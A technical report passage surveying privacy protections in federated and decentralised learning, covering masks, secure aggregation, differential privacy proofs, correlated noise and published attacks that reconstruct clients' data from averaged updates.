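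The hiding is not perfect, because the starting values have a finite spread. Li and colleagues measure the leak by mutual information, the average number of bits that a message reveals about a private number. For data with variance $\sigma_s^2$ and normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma_r^2$,

$$I \le \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \sigma_s^2/\sigma_r^2\right)$$

Noise with 10 times the variance of the data limits the leak to about 0.07 bits, and noise with 100 times the variance limits it to about 0.007 bits. But this bound applies to one number in one message. For a model with a million parameters, a limit of 0.007 bits per parameter would allow a leak of up to about 7,000 bits per message (calculated from the formula).

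Li and colleagues simulated 20 clients on averaging, least squares and sparse regression. Even when the noise had a million times the variance of the data, the clients reached the correct answer at the usual rate, though from a larger initial error. In 100,000 simulated runs of averaging, no single message revealed more than the final average did, whereas the first message of the unmasked method revealed everything. All three problems are convex, so the results don't show how the method performs on neural networks.

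### A lossless scheme for decentralised learning

In *Lossless Privacy-Preserving Aggregation for Decentralized Federated Learning*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2025) apply cancelling masks to neural networks. Like Gao and colleagues, they start from gradient tracking, in which a client's first estimate of the overall gradient is its own gradient. The client therefore has to mask that estimate before sending it.

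Before training, each client sends a list of random numbers to each neighbour. It then adjusts its first estimate by adding the numbers it sent and subtracting the numbers it received. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged. The adjustments sum to zero over all clients, so the estimates still add up to the true total gradient.

Miao and colleagues claim that this protects gradients $\sqrt{2}$ times as well as independent noise of the same scale. The factor comes from the difference between two independent random numbers, which has $\sqrt{2}$ times the standard deviation of one. But they state the claim in terms of the privacy budget of differential privacy, which limits how much the probability of an outcome can change, and a larger standard deviation doesn't necessarily lower that limit. With the Laplace noise they use, the budget is $\Delta/\beta$ both for one random number and for the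 difference between two, where $\Delta$ is the most the gradient can change and $\beta$ is the scale of the noise. This calculation is not in their paper.

The receiving neighbour also knows some of the noise. In the paper's three-client example, client 1 adds noise that it sent to client 2 and subtracts noise that it received from client 3. Client 2 can remove the noise it received from client 1, which leaves only the single random number from client 3. If clients 2 and 3 collude, they can remove all the noise.

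Later messages have less protection because the clients add noise only once, and averaging spreads it until it has cancelled almost everywhere. The later changes in each client's gradient have no mask. In a fully connected network, a client that knows the weights can recover these changes by a subtraction similar to the one that works against the scheme of Gao and colleagues.

Miao and colleagues tested five fully connected clients over 50 rounds. The attack error in the table is the mean squared error of reconstructions from Zhu and colleagues' gradient-matching attack.

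| Data | Accuracy: no noise | Independent noise | Cancelling noise | Attack error: no noise | Independent noise | Cancelling noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.2% | 90.9% | 92.3% | 0.37 | 9.8 | 12.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 74.3% | 67.0% | 74.6% | 1.7 | 10.8 | 15.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.2% | 25.3% | 39.3% | 30.3 | 61.3 | 63.6 |
| Adult | 84.4% | 75.7% | 84.3% | 0.06 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Rcv1 | 91.0% | 56.1% | 91.0% | 216.4 | 215.4 | 216.8 |
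| Covtype | 76.6% | 64.1% | 76.6% | 7,897 | 7,897 | 7,898 |

The accuracy results support calling the method "lossless", but the privacy results are weaker. On Rcv1 and Covtype, the attack did equally badly without any noise, so those tests don't show whether the noise protects data. On the other four datasets, the attack's error was 4% to 40% higher than with independent noise. Miao and colleagues do not describe an attacker that first subtracts the noise it exchanged with its victim.

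### What secure aggregation adds

In ordinary federated learning, clients have no private links to each other, and their messages go through the server. Secure aggregation solves this with key agreement. Two clients exchange public messages through the server and compute a shared secret from them, but the server can't feasibly compute it. In the version that Byrd, Mugunthan and colleagues (2022) use in *Collusion Resistant Federated Learning with Oblivious Distributed Differential Privacy*, client $i$ then sends

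$$y_i = w_i + \sum_{j>i} r_{ij} - \sum_{k<i} r_{ki} \pmod p$$

Here $w_i$ is a model parameter, stored with a fixed number of decimal places, and $r_{ij}$ is the mask that clients $i$ and $j$ derive from their secret. They can derive a new mask in every round without another exchange. Every pair shares a mask, so the honest clients are connected as long as at least two remain. But the guarantee now depends on a mathematical problem being too hard for the adversary to solve.

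Phones often lose their connection mid-round, and the masks then no longer cancel. If client 3 in the first example drops out before sending its 20, the server adds 26 and 28 and gets 24 modulo 30 instead of 11. The error is random, so the round's result is unusable.

Bonawitz and colleagues' 2017 secure aggregation protocol can recover when clients drop out. Each client splits its key into shares beforehand and distributes them, so that a large enough group of survivors can rebuild the missing masks. But a missing message might only be late, and the server could then unmask it when it arrives. Each client therefore adds a second, private mask and distributes shares of that too. For any client, the survivors reveal either the shared masks or the private one, never both. Byrd and colleagues use the simpler version without dropouts.

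The main drawback is that the method scales poorly. According to *Scalable and Differentially Private Distributed Aggregation in the Shuffled Model* (Ghazi, Pagh and Velingker, 2019), each client's computation and the total communication both grow with the square of the number of clients. The 5,000 clients that Byrd and colleagues simulated form about 12.5 million pairs. The connectivity condition suggests that clients could reduce this work by sharing masks with only some of the others, but fewer colluders could then isolate a client.

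Ghazi and colleagues avoid pairwise masks. Each client splits its own number into random pieces, for example 12 into 7, 25 and 10 modulo 30, and a shuffler mixes the pieces from all clients before the server adds them up. The total communication grows only slightly faster than the number of clients, and a client that never sends anything leaves no uncancelled masks in the sum. But everyone has to trust the shuffler not to reveal who sent which piece.

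Neither approach stops all the other clients from working out the last client's contribution by subtracting their own from the total. A dishonest server could arrange this by selecting compromised devices or inventing fake clients. Some designers therefore add noise that stays in the total. Yang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Achieving Secure Model Training and Secure Aggregation to Ensure Bidirectional Privacy-Preservation*, combine large masks that cancel with a small amount of noise that remains. *Optimizing Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning with Generalized Correlated Noise* (2025) counts only the noise that a coalition can't reproduce because none of its members holds the random seed.

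### What the exact sum reveals

Any method that returns an exact total also reveals whatever can be deduced from it, including the honest clients' combined total. Li and colleagues call a method perfectly secure if it reveals nothing more.

A large group protects a single number well because the other clients' values act as noise in the total. If $k$ honest clients hold independent, normally distributed values with the same variance, their total reveals $\tfrac12\log_2\frac{k}{k-1}$ bits about each value (calculated from Li and colleagues' definition). This is 0.5 bits for two clients, 0.08 for ten and 0.007 for a hundred.

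Gradients often don't behave like this. In the text model that McMahan and colleagues mention, the gradient is zero for every word the user didn't type. If only one client's user typed a rare word, every other client adds zero at that word's entry. The total then reveals that somebody typed the word, but not who. Suliman and colleagues found a similar weakness in secure aggregation in their Gboard simulation.

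Images can be recovered from summed updates too. If clients take one local step each and the server weights all their examples equally, the summed gradient equals the gradient of one large batch, apart from a known scale factor. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered every image from batches of 128 CIFAR-100 pictures on a small untrained network. Their attack would work equally well if eight clients had contributed 16 pictures each through secure aggregation. The server wouldn't know which client had sent which picture, but a recognisable face or a name on a medical scan would still identify the person.

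## The case that only calibrated noise gives a guarantee

Cancelling masks can hide everything except the total, but the exact total can still reveal information about a client. Differential privacy limits that leak too, because its definition covers everything an adversary sees, including the final result. Some randomness therefore has to stay in that result. None of the schemes described so far fully meets the definition unless clients add noise that remains in the result.

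### What the definition requires

Let $M(D)$ be everything the adversary observes when clients train on the data $D$. The method $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible observations,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

Neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ are identical except for one record or one client's data. The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ limits how much that difference can change the probability of any outcome, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose $\delta$ is zero and an adversary initially thinks $D$ and $D'$ are equally likely. After seeing everything, it can correctly guess which dataset was used at most 52% of the time if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, 73% if it is 1 and 99.97% if it is 8 (calculated from the definition).

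What an $\varepsilon$ guarantees depends on whose data it protects. Bellet and colleagues let neighbouring datasets differ in one record held by one client. Cyffers and Bellet (2020), in *Privacy Amplification by Decentralization*, let them differ in everything one client holds, which is much harder to hide. A record-level guarantee extends to groups of records, but according to *Federated Learning Architecture* (2026), changing the data of $t$ individuals multiplies the privacy budget $\varepsilon$ by $t$. A client with 600 records and a budget of 0.1 per record would therefore have a total budget of 60, which gives effectively no protection.

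The guarantee holds whatever the adversary already knows, because the inequality must hold for every pair of neighbours, including the pair an adversary faces when it knows every record but one. Suppose side information makes one value of that record nine times as likely as another. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, the observations can raise this ratio to at most 9.95. Further calculation doesn't help the adversary, because anything it computes from the observations satisfies the same inequality.

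Non-identifiability has no such protection: in the averaging example, knowing the range of everyone's values was enough to narrow down client 2's.

### A secret factor fails the definition

Suppose a client's gradient is a single number $g$, and the client sends $\lambda g$, where $\lambda$ is a secret positive factor. Let $g$ be 1 for one dataset and −1 for a neighbouring one, and let $S$ be the set of positive numbers.

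1. If $g = 1$, the message is always positive, so it lies in $S$ with probability 1.
2. If $g = -1$, the message is always negative, so it lies in $S$ with probability 0.
3. The definition then requires $1 \le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot 0 + \delta$, so $\delta$ must be at least 1.

With $\delta = 1$ the inequality holds for any method, including one that publishes the raw data. The proof doesn't depend on how the client draws $\lambda$, so a wider range of factors makes no difference. (This proof and the variations below apply the definition directly and do not come from a published paper.)

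Random factors that can be negative hide the sign of $g$, but not whether it is zero. If $g$ is 0, the message is always 0. If $g$ is 1 and the client draws $\lambda$ from a continuous distribution such as the normal, the message is nonzero with probability 1, so $\delta$ must again be 1. In a text model whose gradient is zero for every word the user didn't type, an observer could use this difference to tell whether the user typed a particular word.

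The guarantee fails more easily when one factor multiplies a whole gradient. A single number loses the guarantee when one record changes its sign or moves it to or from zero, but a longer gradient loses it when one record changes its direction at all. For example, every message for the gradient (3, 4) lies on the ray from the origin through (3, 4), and every message for (3, 4.01) lies on a different ray, so no message could come from both.

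Wang and Poor draw a separate positive factor for each entry, which hides the gradient's direction but preserves every sign. Even gradients with matching signs can be easy to tell apart. If the factor is uniform between 0 and $2\bar\lambda$, an entry of 1 never produces a message above $2\bar\lambda$, while an entry of 2 does so half the time, so this one entry forces $\delta$ to be at least 1/2. If 20 entries double, $\delta$ must exceed 0.999999.

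These proofs concern the product of factor and gradient, which is what the adversary sees in Wang and Poor's own theorem. The messages clients actually send in their scheme also contain the client's weighted model, but an eavesdropper can subtract that part in the first round if all clients start from the same public model. If the privacy guarantee fails for one message, it fails for the whole scheme, because the adversary can ignore the other messages.

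### A random projection comes closer

These proofs don't always apply to a secret matrix that blends all the entries together. In *FedRP* (Narimani and Tavassolipour, 2025), the clients share a random matrix $A$ that the server doesn't know, and each client sends $Aw$, a few numbers computed from its model $w$. If the client sends only one number, that number follows a normal distribution whose variance depends on the length of $w$ but not its direction. Two models of similar length therefore produce messages with similar distributions.

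Narimani and Tavassolipour's theorem gives a budget of

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\Delta}{\sigma_{\min}}\left(m + \sqrt{8m\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}\right)$$

for a message of $m$ numbers. Here $\Delta$ is the most that one record can change the model, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest length the model may have, which rules out the all-zero model. The formula covers one round, and they note that the budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Their experiments report $\varepsilon/\Delta$ without limiting $\Delta$, so they don't establish a value of $\varepsilon$.

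The formula also considers each client's message separately, although all clients use the same matrix. If two clients train identical models, the server receives identical numbers from them. If one record then changes one of the models, the numbers almost certainly differ. For all the messages the server receives, taken together, $\delta$ is therefore 1 again (a calculation from the published algorithm, not a published criticism).

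### An exact average fails it too

If the total is exact, an adversary that knows every other client's value can subtract those values from it and recover the remaining client's value, however well the messages are hidden.

*Differentially Private Average Consensus* (Tallapragada, Nozari and Cortés, 2015) turned this into a general impossibility result. It covers algorithms in which each client updates its value from its own state and its neighbours' messages, using continuous functions and any kind of noise. If an adversary can read all messages, no such algorithm can give pure differential privacy ($\delta = 0$) for any finite $\varepsilon$ and also make the clients converge to the exact average, even in distribution, the weakest form of convergence.

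The proof compares two starting points that differ only in one client's value, by an amount $d$. With $n$ clients, the two averages differ by $d/n$. After enough rounds, the clients' values are almost certainly less than $d/(2n)$ from the correct average. The adversary knows the other clients' starting values and reads their incoming messages, so it can work out their current values and see which average they are approaching. Messages that lead to one average are therefore almost impossible under the other starting point, which is the same disjointness as with +1 and −1. Allowing a positive $\delta$ doesn't help, because the same inequality then requires $\delta = 1$. This result about $\delta$ is a short extension of the proof, not part of the theorem.

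The theorem is about averaging, but the same reasoning applies to training if the clients converge to one exact optimum and one client's data can shift it. Wang and Poor guarantee this for convex losses, as do Gao and colleagues. Their accuracy guarantees therefore rule out differential privacy against an adversary that sees the final model and knows every other client's data.

Tallapragada and colleagues instead let the clients converge to a random value centred on the true average. They found that this is most accurate when each client adds Laplace noise once, to its starting value, and then averages as usual. If values range from 0 to 12 and $\varepsilon = 1$, the result has a standard error of 9.8 with three clients and 0.17 with 10,000 (calculated for this example).

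### Which scheme can meet which definition

The table applies the proofs above to the schemes in earlier sections. "Not proved" means the designers gave no proof, not that one is impossible. Statistical hiding given the sum means the messages are equally likely, or nearly so, for any two sets of honest inputs with the same total.

| Scheme | Non-identifiability | Entropy or error bound | Statistical hiding given the sum | Differential privacy |
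|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random step sizes and shares (Wang and Poor) | For a gradient's size, not its sign | Yes, for one product in one round | No | No |
| Random weights in early rounds (Cheng and colleagues; Gao and colleagues) | Yes, with a neighbour outside the collusion | Not proved | No, because a zero stays zero | No |
| Surpluses and coded gradients (Atallah) | Not proved | Not proved | Not proved | No, if the first model is public |
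| Secret encoding matrices (Hayati and colleagues) | Not proved | Not proved | Not proved | Only for each number separately |
| Secret projection (Narimani and Tavassolipour) | Not proved | Not proved | No | Only for one client's message in one round |
| Cancelling masks with wraparound | Yes | Yes, apart from what the total reveals | Yes, exactly | No |
| Cancelling masks without wraparound | Yes | Yes, apart from what the total reveals | Approximately | No |
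| Calibrated noise that stays in the result | Yes | Yes | Approximately | Yes |

The entries for masks assume that the honest clients stay connected, and every entropy bound assumes some distribution for the private data. Masks with wraparound fail differential privacy only because they reveal the exact total.

### Setting the size of the noise

Noise can protect a gradient when random factors don't, because it makes the outputs of different gradients overlap. Suppose a client adds Laplace noise with scale $2/\varepsilon$ to a gradient $g$ that is either +1 or −1. The probability density at an output $z$ is proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon|z-g|/2}$. The distances from $z$ to +1 and to −1 differ by at most 2, so at every $z$ the two densities differ by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.

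This requires a limit on how far apart two gradients can be, and neural networks don't provide one. Clients therefore clip. They choose a maximum length $C$ and shrink any longer gradient to it:

$$g \;\leftarrow\; \frac{g}{\max(1,\ \lVert g\rVert / C)}$$

With $C = 1$, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Adding or removing one clipped gradient changes a sum by at most $C$, while replacing it can change the sum by $2C$. A common rule, which Yang and colleagues use, gives each entry Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$, where

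$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon} \qquad (\varepsilon < 1)$$

In a calculated example with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, $\sigma$ is about 9.7. For a model with a million parameters, the noise vector has a length of about 9,700, compared with at most 1 for the clipped gradient. If 10,000 clients each add this noise and the server averages their gradients, the averaged noise has a length of about 97. If a trusted server instead adds the noise once to the sum, the noise in the average has a length of only about 0.97.

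That gap of $\sqrt{n}$, here a factor of 100, separates local from central differential privacy. Clients trust a server with their raw updates under the central version, whereas the local version assumes an adversary sees everything they send.

Each round uses more of the privacy budget. Adding the budgets of all the rounds always gives a valid total, but tighter accounting gives one that grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds when $\varepsilon$ is small.

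### How decentralisation reduces the noise

If the links in a network without a server are secure, no single client sees every message. Cyffers and Bellet used this to define network differential privacy, a weaker form of differential privacy that limits what each client can learn from the messages it sends and receives.

In the paper's simplest algorithm, a running total travels around a ring of $n$ clients, and each client adds its value. Only one in every $n-1$ additions includes noise. Each time the total returns to a client, exactly one other client has added noise since it left, which protects all the values added on the way. With 100 clients and 10 laps, the final error is $\sqrt{10}$ times the noise of one addition. This is a tenth of the error when every client adds noise every time ($\sqrt{1000}$), and it matches the accuracy of using a trusted server.

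The saving disappears if clients collude. A client's two neighbours on the ring can subtract the total it received from the total it sent, which reveals the client's value exactly unless the client added noise. Cyffers and Bellet therefore also let the total travel at random between clients that are all connected to one another. This method tolerates a fixed number of colluders, with some loss of privacy, and also works for gradient descent.

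*Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (2025) notes that in other networks, the guarantee between two clients gets stronger the further apart they are. How much stronger depends partly on how the privacy loss is calculated. The original analysis of one algorithm gave no benefit to clients one or two links apart. Bellet and colleagues used a different proof to recalculate the guarantee for the same algorithm with the same noise, on networks that included the friends of one Facebook user and 271 servers of the video platform PeerTube. They found up to ten times less leakage at those short distances than the original analysis had allowed for, and at least a hundred times less at three links or more.

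### How correlated noise reduces it further

Clients can also coordinate their noise so that most of it cancels in the sum. With two clients, client 1 adds $U + V$ and client 2 adds $U - V$, where $U$ is small and $V$ is very large. Each message is extremely noisy, but the noise in the total is only $2U$. $V$ works like a cancelling mask, and $U$ provides the differential privacy that a mask can't.

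Pathegama, Avasarala and colleagues (2026) prove in *Local Differential Privacy with Correlated Noise Achieves Central-DP Optimal Cost* that correlated noise can get as close as desired to the best accuracy possible with a trusted server, even with $\delta = 0$. Independent noise has $n$ times the squared error. Their guarantee holds even if the server knows every other client's data and noise, whereas a purely cancelling mask would then reveal the remaining client's value. They leave open how clients could generate this noise securely and efficiently.

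Earlier work had similar results for Gaussian noise. In *The Privacy Power of Correlated Noise in Decentralized Learning* (2024), neighbours exchange secret random seeds and use them to generate the part of the noise that cancels. On MNIST, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the central version, while independent local noise lowered it by almost ten points at the smallest privacy budget. The guarantee depends on the adversary not knowing the seeds.

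Noise can also cancel over time. Each new model contains the sum of all steps so far, so fresh noise at every step accumulates. If later noise partly cancels earlier noise, less accumulates, but each step then needs more noise to keep the same guarantee. Bellet and colleagues calculate the best balance between the two for a given network. Each client correlates only its own noise, so it doesn't have to trust its neighbours. In a test on house prices, their method reduced the final error by 31% on average at the same $\varepsilon$, or needed half the $\varepsilon$ for the same error. A simpler rule, which subtracts all of the previous step's noise, did much worse.

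Bienstock, Kumar and Polychroniadou, in *DMM*, adapt this method for clients who don't trust the server. Different clients take part in each round, so they pass on their noise and gradients as secret shares, which reveal nothing unless enough clients combine them. *DMM* outperformed the best earlier method without a trusted server on both handwriting recognition and next-word prediction. It requires that corrupted and disconnected clients together make up less than half of each round's participants.

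### The cost in accuracy

Designers of obfuscation schemes object that noise spoils the model. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) also states that noise "inevitably decreases the accuracy" of federated learning. In Wang and Poor's comparison, noise that stopped the attack reduced the classifier to chance accuracy. Narimani and Tavassolipour got the same result with a 138-million-parameter network, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10%. Neither test is a fair measure of differential privacy, because Wang and Poor didn't tie their noise to any $\varepsilon$, and Narimani and Tavassolipour didn't clip.

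Calibrated and coordinated noise does better. Yang and colleagues used it and lost less than 6% of accuracy at $\varepsilon = 1$, compared with up to 20% for rival methods that protect both the clients' updates and the server's model. But they define the privacy budget for a single record, so we can infer little from the result about protecting a whole client.

Some tasks need so little noise that they lose almost no accuracy. Federated decision trees in *Towards Explainable Federated Learning* (2026) had an error only 1.18% higher at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ than without noise. *Fed-IGTD* (2026), which turns tabular data into images for a neural network, kept its accuracy on five datasets down to $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Its clients add noise once, to a small statistic used to arrange the images, so the guarantee covers that statistic but not the later model updates.

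The objection that noise reduces accuracy is therefore strongest when the model is large, training runs for many rounds, there are few clients, and the guarantee covers all of a client's data. It is weak for simple statistics and small models with many participants. Obfuscation schemes avoid the loss of accuracy only by giving up the guarantee that causes it, so comparing accuracy alone favours them unfairly.

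### Which client owned a record?

Even calibrated noise may not give the protection that matters to a client. In a source inference attack, the server already knows that a record was in the training data and tries to infer which client it came from. If a hospital specialises in cancer, linking a patient's record to that hospital suggests that the patient has cancer.

To infer which client holds a record, the server computes the loss of each client's model on that record and picks the client with the smallest loss. *Source Inference Attacks* (2023) tested this with ten clients, so random guessing would succeed 10% of the time. On CIFAR-10, with ten passes over the local data per round, the attack succeeded 51% of the time when clients held similar mixes of images and 62.5% when their mixes were very different.

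Athanasiou, Jung and Palamidessi (2026), in *Protection Against Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, conclude from the earlier experiments that differential privacy does little against this attack unless it severely reduces accuracy. Clients' models differ mainly because the clients hold different kinds of data, so the noise has to be large to make the models indistinguishable.

This doesn't contradict the definition. A guarantee for single records limits how much what the server sees can change if one deer picture moves from one client to another. The server learns that a client's other pictures are mostly of deer, which would be true without that record. A budget that covers all of a client's data limits the attack, but it has to be small. With ten clients, no other information about who owned the record and $\delta = 0$, the attacker's success rate is at most 12% for a total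 local budget of 0.1 and at most 45% for a budget of 1 (calculated from the definition).

Large privacy budgets allow other inferences too. *IntraShuffler* (Riya, Kotevska and Sun, 2026) studied clients that clip their updates and add noise according to budgets they choose themselves. A server that knew those budgets trained a neural network to remove some of the noise. The server then inferred general properties of clients' data with 0.78 accuracy and linked updates from the same client across rounds. Clients with large budgets, such as 8, were the most exposed.

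Hiding the individual models works better against source inference. Athanasiou and colleagues have clients split each parameter into bits, which a trusted shuffler mixes so that the server learns only the sum. The attack then did no better than guessing, because the server had no separate models to compare. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, rounding lowered accuracy by about two percentage points, and the method required 1.8 times the traffic. Shuffling alone gives no differential privacy, since the sum remains exact, but clients can also add noise. With InstaHide, which obscures private images by blending them with public ones, the attack succeeded about half the time on MNIST, slightly more often than without it.

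## The case that mixing can be undone

Averaging alone doesn't reliably hide clients' data, though it would avoid the loss of accuracy that calibrated noise causes. Each average is a linear equation in the clients' values, so an attacker that knows the weights and collects as many independent equations as there are unknown values can solve for all of them. This applies even in a network without a server, where a distant client's value passes through several rounds of mixing before any part of it reaches the attacker.

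### Solving for a distant client's value

Three clients are again in a line, but their values are now 3, 6 and 12. Client 1 is the attacker, and client 2, in the middle, gives each value a weight of 1/3.

1. Client 2 sends its value, 6.
2. Client 2 averages 3, 6 and 12 and sends the result, 7.
3. The attacker multiplies 7 by 3 to get the total, 21, and subtracts the 3 and the 6. Client 3 must hold 12.

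Client 3 never sent the attacker anything. El Mrini and colleagues extended this calculation to networks of any shape. Their attacker builds a knowledge matrix $K$ with one column per client and one row for each value it knows. For a message that client $v$ sends after $t$ rounds of mixing, the row is row $v$ of $W^t$, because each round multiplies the starting values by the mixing matrix $W$ once more. In the example, the equations are

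$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \\ x_3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 6 \\ 7 \end{pmatrix}$$

The attacker then uses row reduction, which adds and subtracts multiples of the rows until the matrix is as simple as possible. A row that ends up with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere reveals one client's value. Here, subtracting the first two rows from three times the third gives (0, 0, 1), and the same steps on the right-hand side give 12, which is the third client's value.

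The knowledge matrix depends on the weights but not on the private values, so anyone who knows the weights can work out, before clients enter any data, which of them an attacker could expose. El Mrini and colleagues suggest using this to audit a network.

Some clients stay hidden because they are interchangeable. Suppose a fourth client is also a neighbour of client 2, and client 2 gives all four values equal weight. The values of clients 3 and 4 then have the same coefficient in every message, so the attacker learns only their sum. If client 2 instead gave them weights of 0.4 and 0.2, the ratio of their coefficients would be 2 to 1 in one message and 1.6 to 1 in the next, and the attacker could solve for both values (calculated for this example, with fixed, symmetric weights). Uneven weights therefore hide less than equal ones if the attacker knows the weights.

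It is hard to tell from a network's shape which clients are safe. In one four-client network that El Mrini and colleagues examined, the attacker could determine only two of the four values, but adding a fifth client exposed everyone's. Adding a client elsewhere sharply reduced the share of values exposed.

### How many clients averaging exposes

El Mrini and colleagues tested the attack on random networks of various sizes and densities. A single attacker could typically recover many values from well beyond its own neighbourhood, and the share rose when the network had more links or more attackers colluded. In a random network of 50 clients, the attack recovered everything it could within eight rounds.

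The experiments also used friendship networks from Facebook, including one of 148 people. An attacker usually recovered the values of most people in its own cluster of friends, and sometimes those of people in other clusters. An attacker's number of neighbours was the best predictor of the share of clients it exposed, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Clients farther from the attacker were less likely to be exposed, but that correlation was only about −0.5.

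Secure aggregation between neighbours doesn't stop the attack. If each client learns only the weighted sum of its neighbours' values, the attacker is in the same position as if it had a single neighbour that sent it those sums. The attacker needs a slightly different knowledge matrix but may still be able to solve for many clients, as it did in the three-client line.

### From fixed values to changing gradients

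Training is harder to attack than averaging because every client adds a new gradient in every round. The number of unknowns grows at least as fast as the number of equations, so the attacker can't solve the system exactly.

El Mrini and colleagues get around this by assuming that each client's gradient barely changes during the attack. They model it as a constant plus zero-mean random noise. Each client then has only one unknown gradient, however many rounds the attacker watches.

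Suppose the three clients start from a model of 0 and take steps of 3, 6 and 12. Client 2 sends 6, averages the three copies to get 7, takes another step of 6 and sends 13. The attacker assumes that client 2's step hasn't changed, so it subtracts 6 from 13 to get 7 and finds client 3's step of 12 as before. If client 2's second step was really 6.5, it sends 13.5, and the attacker calculates client 3's step as 13.5 instead of 12. The attacker's error of 0.5 in the near client's step triples to 1.5 for the distant client.

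For larger networks, let $g$ be the list of the other clients' constant steps and $V$ the part of the mixing matrix that describes how those clients weight each other's values. After $t$ rounds of mixing, their copies of the model are

$$\Big(\sum_{i=0}^{t} V^i\Big)\, g \;+\; \text{the attacker's own contribution} \;+\; \text{noise}$$

A step that a client took $i$ rounds ago has been mixed $i$ times since, which explains the powers of $V$. Anything that passed through the attacker is part of the attacker's own messages, so the attacker can calculate and subtract that contribution. The remaining equations are slightly inconsistent because the gradients changed a little, so the attacker uses least squares to find the steps that fit all the equations with the smallest total squared error. Finally, it applies an ordinary gradient inversion attack to each recovered gradient.

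This method also needs the clients to start with similar models, or the differences between their models would hide the gradients. Clients often start from the same model anyway, and their models become similar again as training converges. Some algorithms have clients average several times between gradient steps, which helps the attacker because the gradients stay constant during those rounds.

### Images from 28 steps away

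In the first training experiments, each client trained a logistic regression model on one CIFAR-10 image. The attacker can compute the image exactly from this model's gradient, so any errors came from undoing the mixing. The network linked its 15 clients in the same pattern as marriages linked families in fifteenth-century Florence. Most clients, except those on the edge of the network, could reconstruct a large share of the others' images.

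El Mrini and colleagues counted an image as reconstructed if its PSNR was above 10, a lenient threshold that allows typical pixel errors of up to about a third of the brightness range.

In a harder test, 31 clients formed a line with the attacker at one end. The attacker recovered informative images from clients up to 28 steps away. With a small convolutional network and handwritten digits, the attacker used Geiping and colleagues' search for the last stage and recovered accurate images from clients up to 26 steps away.

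These results depended on favourable conditions. The attack began when the model was close to convergence, so the gradients were stable, and it ran for about as many rounds as the longest distance in the network. The step size was 0.00001 in the Florentine network and 0.000001 for the convolutional network on the line. With larger steps, the gradients changed too much and the reconstructions failed. Each client also had only one image, so the attacker didn't have to separate the images in a batch.

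The example with an error of 0.5 suggests why the conditions are so strict. If every weight in the line is 1/3, the gradient of a client 28 steps away first reaches the attacker with a weight of about one in 7.6 trillion (calculated for this report). Tiny changes in the gradients of nearer clients can be larger than that contribution. Later messages carry more of the distant gradient, but the long-range attack still depends on very stable gradients and very precise messages.

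El Mrini and colleagues acknowledge that real training typically violates their assumption, but they found that the attack tolerates small violations. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* treats the assumption as the attack's main limitation. For plain averaging, the attack doesn't need this assumption, and its answers are exact.

### What a direct neighbour can do

Attacks on neighbours need weaker conditions. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, identify three situations in which a client can compute a neighbour's gradient exactly:

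- In the first round, if all clients start from the same model, the attacker subtracts that model from the neighbour's message.
- Once the clients agree on a model, it can do the same with the model they share.
- In any round, if the attacker has links to all the victim's neighbours, it has received everything the victim averaged. It can therefore repeat the victim's calculation and subtract the result from the victim's next message.

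In the third case, the attacker recovered recognisable images from batches of 16. The attacker doesn't need to know in advance who the victim's neighbours are. It can try different groups of the models it received in the previous round and choose the group whose average is closest to the victim's next message. The small remaining difference is the victim's gradient step. This search depends on the victim giving its neighbours equal weight, as in the standard method that Pasquini and colleagues studied.

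A malicious client with the same links can also send the victim a model that cancels all the other contributions, which lets the attacker choose the victim's average. Like a malicious server, the attacker can choose a model that makes the next gradient easy to invert. The cancellation also depends on knowing the victim's mixing weights.

Having fewer links creates a different problem, because each client's model then mostly reflects its own data and that of nearby clients, especially early in training. In a chain of five clients, the fifth client's update makes up only 1/54 of what reaches the first client's model, while the second client's makes up half. Pasquini and colleagues used this to infer whether particular records were in a client's training data. A curious client in a decentralised network guessed better than one in ordinary federated learning, where clients see only the overall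 average.

The attacker can improve its guess by subtracting the average of its other neighbours' models from the victim's model, which partly isolates the victim's contribution. This works best when the clients' models nearly agree, because the average then closely approximates what all the models share. Earlier in training, the attacker learns more from the victim's model without the subtraction.

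Pasquini and colleagues conclude that no decentralised network protects clients from a curious participant as well as a central server does. If clients have many links, an attacker can cancel out other clients' contributions, and if they have few, each model reveals too much about its owner. However, an ordinary server sees every client's update, so decentralised training removes one powerful observer but creates many potential ones.

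### Combining secure sums

If neighbours use secure aggregation, an attacker sees only sums of their updates, but it can still recover an individual update by comparing sums. Pasquini and colleagues describe an attacker that controls two clients whose neighbours are the same, except that only one is connected to the victim. Subtracting one client's sum from the other's gives the victim's update, however securely each sum is computed.

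Dekker, Erkin and Conti (2023), in *Topology-Based Reconstruction Prevention for Decentralised Learning*, studied sums that overlap in less obvious ways. In their example, three colluding clients learn that the first and second private values add up to 7, the first and third to 13, and the second and third to 8. Adding these sums and halving the result gives the total of the three values, 14. Subtracting each sum from 14 shows that the third client's value is 7, the second's is 1 and the first's is 6.

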